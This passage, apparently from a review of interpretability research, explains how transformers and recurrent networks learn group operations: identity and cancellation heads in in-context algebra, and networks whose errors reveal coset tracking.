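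Todd and colleagues read the associativity scores as a sign of partial learning, but a network could get similar scores without using associativity. For the question bb, cancellation rules out b and d, leaving k and m, so a guess would be right half the time. Associativity also seems to matter little for overall performance. Among networks of various sizes that answered at least 93% of held-out questions correctly, accuracy on associativity ranged from 52% to 88%.

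### New groups, and tables that are not groups

Of the five groups with eight elements, only C₈ and D₄ were in the training data. The network was almost as accurate on the other three, even when neither the question nor its reverse appeared earlier in the sequence. This out-of-distribution test avoids the difficulty with unseen symbols, because the letters are familiar and only the relations between them are new.

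Todd and colleagues also tried three structures that lack some of the properties of a group:

- In a semigroup, the operation is associative, but there may be no identity and no inverses. With enough facts, accuracy was nearly perfect. That could be an easy success, since some semigroups have very simple tables, such as one in which every product is the same element.
- A finite quasigroup is a Latin square, so cancellation works but associativity may not. Accuracy on held-out questions never exceeded 50%.
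- A magma can have any table at all. Accuracy was close to zero, which is no great failing, because the other entries need not say anything about the missing one.

On quasigroup questions that cancellation alone can settle, accuracy reached 100% at around 50 facts, so the network can apply this rule outside groups. However, with 200 random facts about a single eight-element quasigroup in a sequence, cancellation would settle about 99% of held-out questions, and the network got at most half of them right. One possible reason is that the network treats a fact such as xy = y as proof that x is the identity. That inference is valid in a group, but such facts also occur in quasigroups that have no identity.

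### How much the five rules explain

Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each rule and counted how many questions it could answer. They applied the programs in a fixed order, so each got credit only for questions that the earlier ones had left unsolved. On held-out questions, where neither kind of copying works, the results averaged over sequence lengths were:

| | Share of held-out questions |
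|---|---|
| Identity | 28.7% |
| Cancellation, of those left | 39.1% |
| Associativity, of those left | 16.9% |
| All three rules | 84.7% |
| Network's accuracy | 87.3% |

On ordinary sequences, which allow copying, the five rules cover 90.4% of questions and the network answers 92.4% correctly.

The gap of 2.6 percentage points on held-out questions understates how much the explanation leaves out. The figure is correct only if the network solves every question that associativity can solve, but its accuracy on the associativity test set was about 60%. If the same rate applies here, associativity accounts for about 10 points instead of 17, and the unexplained part grows to about 9.

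Guessing could explain much of this gap. The programs get no credit for narrowing the answer down to two letters, but a network that does the same and then guesses is right half the time. The published gap is largest in short sequences, where several candidates often remain. Giving the programs half a point when they leave two candidates, and a third of a point when they leave three, would show how much of the gap is still unexplained.

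### Two attention heads and one identity

Kvinge and colleagues had no test for the identity in hidden activations. Todd and colleagues found a structure that corresponds to the identity in the output of the last attention layer at the equals sign. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first direction clearly separated questions that involve the identity from the others, whatever the letters and the group.

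Two heads in that layer contribute most to the model's answer. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both operands. Head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers the identity's score. For kd, where k is the identity, head 3.1 raises the scores of k and d, and head 3.6 lowers the score of k, which leaves d as the answer.

The question kk is awkward for this method because its answer is k, the letter that head 3.6 suppresses. Such questions make up a fifth of all identity questions in a three-element group and about 5% in a ten-element group. Testing them separately would show whether the network needs another mechanism to answer them.

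To check that the network uses this structure, Todd and colleagues changed its activations in 5,000 sequences whose final question did not involve the identity. They steered the network by adding or subtracting a multiple of the first principal direction. In some runs, they also replaced a random fact with a false one that made one operand look like the identity.

| Change | Resulting answer | How often |
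|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the identity questions | either operand | 99.2% |
| The same, with a false fact about the left operand | the right operand | 96.1% |
| The same, with a false fact about the right operand | the left operand | 79.6% |
| A false fact, with steering away from the identity questions | the correct answer | 97.0% |

These experiments provide stronger evidence than a probe because the answers changed in the way the explanation predicts. A random disturbance would be unlikely to make the network answer with one of the two operands 99.2% of the time. The false facts also show that the network rejects an operand based on the information given about it in the sequence, which steering alone can't show.

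But the direction may represent only the fact that the answer is one of the operands, rather than representing the identity. In a group, the answer is one of the operands exactly when one of them is the identity, so both descriptions apply to the same questions. The direction appears in the last attention layer, so it may well be a late step that turns an earlier recognition into an answer. Todd and colleagues describe it as a signal to promote the operands, which fits this reading.

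### A different method for other questions

For most other questions without a fact to copy, the network seems to use cancellation. It favours the letters that belong to the same group as the operands and suppresses those that the earlier facts rule out. Head 3.2 attends mainly to the answers of facts with the same left operand as the question, and head 3.4 to those with the same right operand. Both heads lower the scores of the letters they attend to.

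Todd and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching. They took pairs of sequences with different candidates and different ruled-out letters, then searched for a small part of the activations that carried only the candidates. Moving that part from the first sequence to the second should change the answer to the letter that remains when the second sequence's ruled-out letters are removed from the first sequence's candidates. With 16 dimensions of the last attention layer's output, the answer changed as predicted in 99.9% of cases. Because they trained the choice of dimensions to produce this result, some success might be due to the search itself. But the same search failed in most other parts of the network, which makes that less likely.

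A similar search for the ruled-out letters reached only about 75% accuracy. Almost all the failures involved an identity question, either in one of the original sequences or as a result of the patch. When Todd and colleagues left these questions out, accuracy was nearly perfect. This is good evidence that the network handles the identity separately rather than as another case of cancellation.

Todd and colleagues also made sure that one letter, a, never stood for the identity during training. A network with a general rule should still recognise a in that role. This would be a fairer version of the test on withheld elements, because a is familiar in every other role. Probes that used the activations to detect whether cancellation had ruled out a letter were less accurate for a (77%) than for the other letters (81–87%). The researchers suggest that this may be because a never stood for the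 identity in training.

### A head that copies reversed facts even when order matters

The evidence for commutativity looks as strong at first. When Todd and colleagues patched head 3.6 from a sequence that contained the reversed fact into one without it, the probability of the target answer rose by 0.48 on average. No other head had a strong effect. For exact copies of the question, patching the same head raised the probability by 0.91. In cyclic groups, head 3.6 promoted the correct answer above all other letters for 97% of questions whose reverse appeared earlier.

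In dihedral groups, that figure fell to 32.5%. In 97% of cases the head still promoted the letter it attended to, but that letter was often wrong because ab and ba can differ.

A head that always copied the answer to the reversed question would be right whenever the two operands commute. Two different elements commute in 40% of cases in D₃, 57% in D₄ and 33% in D₅. The head's 32.5% is no better than this, so there is no sign that it takes into account whether the operands commute.

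The network as a whole does better, with 98% accuracy on the test set for commutative copying when given 50 facts. According to the project page for *In-Context Algebra*, other mechanisms refine the head's output. Cancellation could do this by ruling out the copied letter. It has fewer facts to use in short sequences, which may be why accuracy was only 89% with ten facts.

The dihedral groups show that the head simply copies the answer from a fact with the same two letters. If the training data had contained only cyclic groups, the head would have looked like a mechanism for commutativity, because the network would have given matching answers for ab and ba, and patching would have confirmed that the head was responsible. A network with a concept of commutativity should rely less on reversed facts once it has seen that ab and ba differ for some pair in the same group. Researchers could test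 this by adding or removing one such pair in a short sequence.

### Which skills came first

Todd and colleagues followed each skill through training and found the same order across random starts and network sizes:

1. The network learned where the equals signs and commas go, which caused the first sharp drop in the loss.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group. At about the same time, it began to promote both operands, and accuracy on identity questions rose to around 50%.
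3. It learned to copy exact facts, which caused another sharp drop, and then reversed ones.
4. It gradually improved on identity and cancellation questions together.
5. It began to solve some of the associativity questions.

The plateau at 50% makes sense if the network had learned to promote both operands but not yet to suppress the identity. It would then have two candidates and choose between them at random. Kvinge and colleagues looked for this kind of separate progress on the identity in networks with fixed symbols and didn't find it.

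However, a score of 50% doesn't show that the network could recognise identity questions at that stage. A network that answered every question with one of the question's operands would score about the same on identity questions and get all the others wrong. Counting how often the network answered with an operand when neither operand was the identity would show whether it was doing this. For example, a network with a width of only 128 answered 62.5% of identity questions correctly but only 9.4% of questions whose answers it could have copied, so its identity score can hardly reflect a good grasp of the facts it was given.

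Todd and colleagues suggest that identity and cancellation improved together because both require the network to suppress letters. The timing fits this explanation, but it is only a correlation. Training a network while blocking one of the two mechanisms would show whether the other depends on it.

### Why the identity appears here

Todd and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing meanings of the letters. A network can't attach a rotation or a matrix to the letter k if k means something new in every sequence. It has to use the relations between letters, and a fact such as kb = b is one of the simplest.

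A theoretical result supports part of this explanation. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study a simplified transformer that predicts the second symbol of a pair. It can do so from an association stored in its weights or by finding an earlier occurrence of the pair in the sequence. Let r be the share of questions about rare symbols, which have no stored association, and v the share of the remaining questions for which the stored association is wrong. Once the network has learned the associations well, the average gradient that trains it to read the sequence shrinks to approximately

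r + (1 − r)v

times its original size. If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19. If the stored associations always work, it is close to zero, and the network has almost no reason to learn from the sequence. If every symbol is new, the factor is 1. Letters with changing meanings resemble this last case, because no stored association is reliable. But the theorem concerns pairs of symbols in transformers that consist mainly of attention layers, so it gives only an analogy for group products.

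Having to infer something from the sequence isn't enough to produce this kind of strategy. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) gave transformers sequences of examples of the form ax + by modulo 29. The numbers kept their usual meanings, but a and b changed between sequences, so the network had to infer them. Networks that could handle new values of a and b still arranged the numbers geometrically, in circles that were arranged in a circle. They solved new questions by multiplying earlier examples by suitable numbers, and deeper networks also added the results. This suggests that changing the meanings of the symbols is what leads to the strategy, although the task also differs from Todd and colleagues' task in other ways.

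Group size is another possible explanation. Products with the identity make up 56% of the table for C₃ and 19% for a group with ten elements, compared with 2% for C₁₀₀. If networks learn the properties that simplify many cases, as Kvinge and colleagues suggested, they should be more likely to learn the identity rule in these smaller groups. The rule also becomes useful very early in a sequence, because a single fact can reveal the identity, whereas cancellation in a ten-element group has to rule out nine letters to determine an answer.

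Training the same transformer on the same small groups, but with a permanent symbol for each of their 76 elements, would help separate these explanations. If the two identity heads still appeared, the frequency of identity questions would be enough to explain them. If the network used rotations and matrices instead, the symbols' changing meanings would be the more likely cause of the heads.

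## Networks that track cosets on the way to the full group

Some networks learn which coset contains the answer long before they can identify the answer, and some never get further. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows how to detect this partial knowledge from the networks' answers.

Their task is a longer version of predicting a product. Each input is a sequence of 100 elements, drawn independently and uniformly from the whole group, and the network must predict the product so far after each element. The main network is a transformer with four layers, a width of 256 and about 3.2 million weights. It usually gets the first few products right, but its accuracy then often settles well above chance and far below 100%. Most of the figures below cover positions 17 to 100, where accuracy has usually settled.

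### One over the size of a coset

The alternating group A₄ consists of the 12 even permutations of four objects. The identity and the three permutations that swap two separate pairs of objects form a subgroup, whose cosets divide A₄ into three blocks of four. We can number the blocks 0, 1 and 2 so that the block number of a product is the sum of its factors' block numbers modulo 3.

A network that could identify the right block but not tell its four elements apart would pick the correct element 25% of the time by guessing. One transformer trained on A₄ output an element of the right block in 99.96% of cases and the exact element in 24.98%.

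The first of these figures is the network's coset accuracy, the share of its answers that lie in the same coset as the correct answer. If a network guesses evenly among the |H| members of a coset, then

exact accuracy = coset accuracy / |H|

For A₄, the formula predicts 99.96%/4, or 24.99%. It has no adjustable numbers and also works for other groups. The table gives the range over three runs per group. SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices.

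| Group | Elements | Members per coset | Predicted accuracy within the right coset | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A₄ | 12 | 4 | 25.00% | 25.00–25.02% |
| D₅ | 10 | 5 | 20.00% | 19.99–20.07% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.50% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S₄ | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S₅ | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

A₄ and SL(2,3) both have three cosets, but those of SL(2,3) are twice as large, and accuracy on SL(2,3) is half that on A₄. For S₄ and S₅, the cosets are the even and the odd permutations, so the networks had learned little more than whether the product was even.

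In two of the three runs on S₅, the network was almost always right about whether the product was even, although its exact accuracy looks like complete failure. The same transformer also scored about 1.7% on A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, where guessing would give the same score.

Zhang and Li examined the probabilities behind each answer and found that the A₄ network split its probability almost evenly among the members of the right coset on nearly every question. Only 0.05% of the probability fell outside that coset. Within it, the probabilities differed from an even split by an average of 0.0002 bits, on a scale where putting all the probability on one member would be 2 bits. This rules out the possibility that the network reached 25% accuracy by answering a quarter of the questions confidently and correctly and failing the rest.

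### What subgroup accuracy misses

Kvinge and colleagues calculate subgroup accuracy on questions selected by their operands. Coset accuracy instead uses all the questions and groups the answers by coset. It would be 100% for a network that has learned only which sums in C₁₀₀ are even, which subgroup accuracy does not detect. Researchers could calculate coset accuracy from the answers of networks they have already trained.

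Coset accuracy needs its own baseline. If a network answers a share p of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other elements, its expected coset accuracy is

p + (1 − p)(|H| − 1)/(|G| − 1)

For the even numbers in C₁₀₀, this is 50.5% when the network's overall accuracy is 2% and 74.7% when it is 50%. Like the consistency scores, coset accuracy is informative only while a network still makes mistakes.

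One also has to choose a subgroup, unless the network's mistakes reveal it. For each true product, Zhang and Li averaged the probabilities that a network gave to each possible answer. They then put products with nearly the same averages in the same set, without specifying a subgroup. In 38 of 41 saved transformers, covering nine groups, this recovered the same kind of cosets as in the table. In the other three, every product was in a set of its own. When structure shows up as confusion between answers, this method partly solves the problem of knowing what to look for, which Kvinge and colleagues set aside.

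Results from linear probes mostly matched the answers. In transformers trained on A₄, SL(2,3) and S₄, probes could read the coset from the last layer more than 99.9% of the time but identified the member within the coset no better than chance. Zhang and Li also give an example of a probe missing a property that a network had learned. The property was the product of two others that linear probes could each read, but the probe for the product was right only 51% of the time.

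### Which cosets a network can keep up to date

The permutations of three objects have a subgroup H = {e, a}, where a swaps the objects in the first two places. A right coset of H contains the elements h⋆q for a fixed q and every h in H. The right cosets are {e, a}, {r, c} and {l, b}. Each corresponds to a different position of the object that started in third place, which is still third after e or a, first after r or c, and second after l or b.

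Someone who watches only this object can track its position as new permutations arrive. If it is in first place and the next permutation is a, it moves to second place. In the table, r⋆a = b and c⋆a = l, and both results are in {l, b}. This works for any subgroup, because multiplying every member of the right coset of q by x gives the right coset of q⋆x.

Combining two summaries is harder. Suppose two people each watch half of a sequence, and each reports that their half moved the object in third place to first place. The whole sequence is r⋆r = l if both halves were r, and c⋆c = e if both were c. These results lie in different cosets, so the two reports don't determine the coset of the whole sequence. The second person followed the object that was in third place at the halfway point, but the object the first person followed was in first place by then.

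Summaries can be combined in this way only if the subgroup is normal, meaning that its left and right cosets are the same. The subgroup {e, r, l} is normal. Its two cosets are the even and odd permutations, and an even permutation followed by an odd one is always odd. The subgroup {e, a} isn't normal, because its left and right cosets differ. The cosets of a normal subgroup form a group, called the quotient group. Every subgroup of an abelian group is normal.

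Zhang and Li prove that any summary of the product that one can update element by element corresponds to the right cosets of some subgroup. They also prove that any summary that one can combine across segments corresponds to a normal subgroup.

This suggests that architectures differ in which cosets they can track. A recurrent network reads one element at a time and carries a state forward, so it could track the cosets of any subgroup. A transformer processes all positions in parallel. Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence that their transformers combine the products of neighbouring segments, with the segments doubling in length from layer to layer. If such a network kept only a coset for each segment, the subgroup would have to be normal. But the theorem is about exact summaries and doesn't determine what a real network learns.

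### From one object to five

Zhang and Li trained two standard kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, with about as many weights as the transformer. On S₅, accuracy rose in steps. They counted a step as a stage if, for some subgroup H, accuracy stayed near 1/|H| for at least 300 training updates and the errors fitted the cosets of H.

| Network | Members per coset at each stage | Final accuracy |
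|---|---|---|
| LSTM, run 1 | 60, 10, 2 | 50.0% |
| LSTM, run 2 | 24, 6, 2 | 100.0% |
| LSTM, run 3 | 60, 4 | 48.7% |
| GRU, run 1 | 60, 12, 3 | 99.7% |
| GRU, run 2 | 60, 12, 3 | 100.0% |
| GRU, run 3 | 60, 12, 3 | 33.2% |

Only the stages with 60-member cosets correspond to a normal subgroup, the even permutations. The second LSTM skipped that stage. It first learned to track one of the five objects, which leaves 24 arrangements of the others, and its accuracy was about 1/24. It then tracked two objects, leaving six arrangements, and then three, leaving two. The GRUs first learned whether the product was even, then also tracked one object, and then two.

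A₅ is a stricter test because its only normal subgroups are the identity and the whole group. All three LSTMs and all three GRUs went through a stage where they tracked two objects. Tracking two objects divides the 60 elements into 20 cosets of three, and accuracy at this stage was about one third. All six networks later reached close to perfect accuracy, although one LSTM then lost it.

No standard transformer showed such a stage. Zhang and Li checked five transformers on S₅ every 50 updates, 7,430 times in total, and found only the division into even and odd permutations. The architecture doesn't seem to rule out other stages, however. When they fed each position's final activations back into the next position, one transformer trained on S₄ did pass through the cosets of a subgroup that isn't normal. It did so again when they reran it from the same random start, but two runs from other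 starts did not.

### Where the wrong answers fall

A network's errors are better evidence that it tracks cosets of three elements than accuracy near one third, which isn't enough on its own. If a wrong answer p lies in the same right coset of the subgroup H as the correct product q, then p = h⋆q for some h in H, so p⋆q⁻¹ is in H. For the three-element subgroup of A₅, only 2 of the 59 possible wrong answers (3.4%) meet this condition. On average, 97.2% of the networks' errors met it.

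Computing q⁻¹⋆p instead of p⋆q⁻¹ checks whether the cosets are right or left. For errors within a right coset, q⁻¹⋆p equals q⁻¹⋆h⋆q for some h in H, and this product is often outside H when H isn't normal. For this subgroup of A₅, it should be in H 10% of the time, and it was 9.8% of the time.

The 97.2% figure is partly a result of how Zhang and Li defined a stage, because their criterion guarantees that at least 85% of errors fall within the coset. They also chose the best fit among all 59 subgroups of A₅, but a chance match is very unlikely, since the second-best subgroup always fitted far worse. The reversed check is weaker evidence than it seems, because its result follows almost automatically from the errors lying in right cosets.

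### Moving a coset from one sequence to another

To test whether the recurrent networks use the coset, Zhang and Li applied activation patching to the six networks trained on A₅. They took two sequences whose products after 50 elements lay in different cosets. They copied part of the network's state from one sequence, the donor, into the other, the recipient, and then ran the network on the recipient's remaining 50 elements. If the patched part carries the coset, the network should follow the two objects from their places in the donor sequence.

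To choose that part, they averaged the states for each of the 20 cosets and found the few directions along which the averages differed most. Three directions were enough in four networks, and the other two needed seven. After the swap, 90.0–99.9% of the answers were in the coset predicted from the donor, compared with about 5% by chance. Swapping everything except these directions left 89.1–99.9% of the answers in the recipient's coset. The networks kept updating the transplanted coset correctly for 50 more elements, so they use this part of their state.

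In the four networks that used three directions, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 pentagonal faces. A dodecahedron has 60 rotations, which combine in the same way as the elements of A₅, and three of these rotations leave any given corner in place. Each corner can therefore stand for a coset of three elements, and each new input can rotate the corners to their next positions. This requires at least three dimensions. As with the clock hands for modular addition, rotation represents the group operation, but here the points stand for cosets that don't form a group.

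Zhang and Li checked the rotations numerically. The best rotation for each input predicted the next averages with a relative squared error of at most 0.0023. When they shuffled the next averages at random, the error was at least 0.64. The states for individual sequences scatter around the averages and follow the rotations less closely.

Transformers treat the coset differently. Of 40 saved transformers, 39 identified the coset reliably at the 51st position. Replacing the corresponding part of their final activations there gave the donor's coset in at least 93% of cases. In a second test, Zhang and Li replaced all the activations at that position one layer earlier, where later positions could still read them, but the answers at later positions nearly always stayed in the original coset. A transformer can look back at the whole input, so it doesn't have to carry the coset forward from one position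 to the next. Its record of the coset could also be spread over many positions.

### Ignoring order in a group where order matters

All the transformers in the table had learned cosets that don't depend on the order of the inputs. In A₄, for example, a network can find the coset by adding block numbers modulo 3. To test whether the transformers ignored order altogether, Zhang and Li shuffled the elements seen so far and compared the network's probabilities before and after, on a scale from 0 bits for identical probabilities to 1 bit for no overlap. In 28 runs on seven non-abelian groups, the average difference was only 0.0012–0.0163 bits at positions after the early ones that the network answered exactly. Shuffling did change the output at those early positions, so the networks were able to use order.

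How much a network can learn about a product without knowing the order of its elements depends on commutators, which are elements of the form x⋆y⋆x⁻¹⋆y⁻¹. A commutator equals e when x and y commute. Commutators and their products form a normal subgroup called the commutator subgroup. In A₄ this is the subgroup with four elements, and in S₄ and S₅ it is the alternating subgroup. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more elements, one can work out a property of the product without the order exactly when the property is the same for all members of each coset of the commutator subgroup.

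One half of the proof is short. The quotient group of the commutator subgroup is abelian, so reordering a sequence never changes the coset of its product. For the other half, compare the sequences x, y, z and x, z, y. A method that ignores order must treat them alike, but

x⋆y⋆z = (x⋆z⋆y)⋆(y⁻¹⋆z⁻¹⋆y⋆z)

and the last bracket is a commutator. Since x can be anything, x⋆z⋆y can be any element of the group. The property must therefore stay the same when any element is multiplied by any commutator, which means that it is constant on each coset.

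A second theorem concerns accuracy. Let f be the number of elements in the commutator subgroup. For random sequences of length t, the best accuracy that any method can reach without using order is at least 1/f and exceeds it by at most

(1 − 1/f)√((t + 3)/2^(t+1))

For A₄ and 17 elements, this is less than 0.7 percentage points, and it shrinks quickly as t grows. The transformer's 24.98% was therefore about the best that a network that ignores order can do.

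### Consequences for tests of commutativity

These transformers would pass a test that checks only whether order affects the output, although their groups aren't commutative. In A₄, about three quarters of random reorderings of a long sequence change the correct answer, but the network's output hardly changes. Ignoring order is a shortcut that gives the right coset and avoids the harder part of the problem. In a cyclic group, the same shortcut always gives the right answer. Similar outputs for both orders in C₁₀₀ therefore don't show whether a network has learned that the group's operation is commutative or discards order.

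The shortcut is even more effective with only two operands. A network that ignores order can answer correctly whenever the operands commute, and otherwise it can guess between g⋆h and h⋆g. If a share s of the pairs commute, its best possible accuracy is (1 + s)/2, which is 52.9% for S₅ and 64% for D₅₀. Accuracy above this bound shows that the network has at least some sensitivity to order. No level of accuracy can show this on an abelian group, because every pair commutes and the bound is 100%.

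Symmetric consistency could also miss the shortcut because it compares only the top answers. When a network divides its probability almost evenly among four elements, tiny differences determine which comes first. The top answers for two orders might then match only about 25% of the time, even though the probabilities are nearly identical. Comparing the full probabilities, as Zhang and Li do, avoids this problem.

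A better test would train one network on both abelian and non-abelian groups, with a label for the group. This would follow the design of Chang and colleagues, who mixed operations in which order matters with others in which it doesn't.

### Training recipes and unexplained plateaus

Which stages appear depends heavily on the training setup. With a higher learning rate, the three GRUs on A₅ were only 3.4–3.6% accurate after 40,000 updates and showed no coset stage. Zhang and Li added the lower rate after seeing this result. The recurrent networks and transformers also differed in learning rate and numerical precision, so architecture may not be the only reason for the contrast in their results. In a follow-up with five new LSTMs on S₅, the preregistered criterion was that at least three would reach a particular stage with two members per coset. Only one did, and patching worked in that network.

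Li, Guo and Andreas had found similar variation in larger transformers trained on S₃ and S₅. Some learned to tell whether the product of the whole sequence was even or odd (its parity) before they learned the product itself, while others learned both together. About half of the GPT-2 models followed each pattern. Pythia language models usually learned parity first when they started from random weights, but not when they had already been trained on text. Training these text-trained models to predict parity beforehand reversed this tendency.

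The choice of inputs matters too. When Zhang and Li used only two elements of D₄ as inputs, a quarter-turn and one reflection, another type of transformer reached more than 99.9% accuracy. With these inputs, the product depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of quarter-turns, the number of reflections, and the number of quarter-turns at even positions. Probes and patching suggested that the networks used such counts. The accuracy of networks trained on these two inputs fell to chance on sequences of all eight elements, but six of those elements had not been inputs in training.

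Some transformers trained on other restricted inputs learned to track cosets that depend on the order of multiplication. One of them, trained on odd permutations from S₄, learned to distinguish six cosets of four elements each. It found the right coset 89% of the time and the exact element 22% of the time, which is again consistent with guessing among the four elements of the coset.

It is still unclear why the other transformers stop where they do. After five million updates on S₄, one correctly identified whether the permutation was even or odd 99.7% of the time, but could track the exact permutation only for the first nine positions. Its accuracy within the right coset was still about 1/12. Transformers are unlikely to lack the capacity in principle. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) notes that transformers with a fixed number of layers should be able to track any solvable group (one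 that can be broken down into abelian layers) if they are wide enough. S₄ and A₄ are both solvable. It is not known when training leads transformers to such solutions.

One possible reason networks plateau at tracking cosets is that the training signals cancel. Two sequences may look alike to the network but have different correct answers within the same coset, so they push its weights in opposing directions. In a transformer trained on A₄, the average signal for telling members of a coset apart was less than 2% as strong at position 40 as at its peak. But when Zhang and Li altered the signals to reduce the cancellation, the network didn't give exact answers at any more positions, so cancellation may accompany the plateau without causing it.

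*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested open and commercial large language models on long state-tracking problems at four levels of difficulty. None of the models reliably solved the third level, which corresponds to solvable groups.
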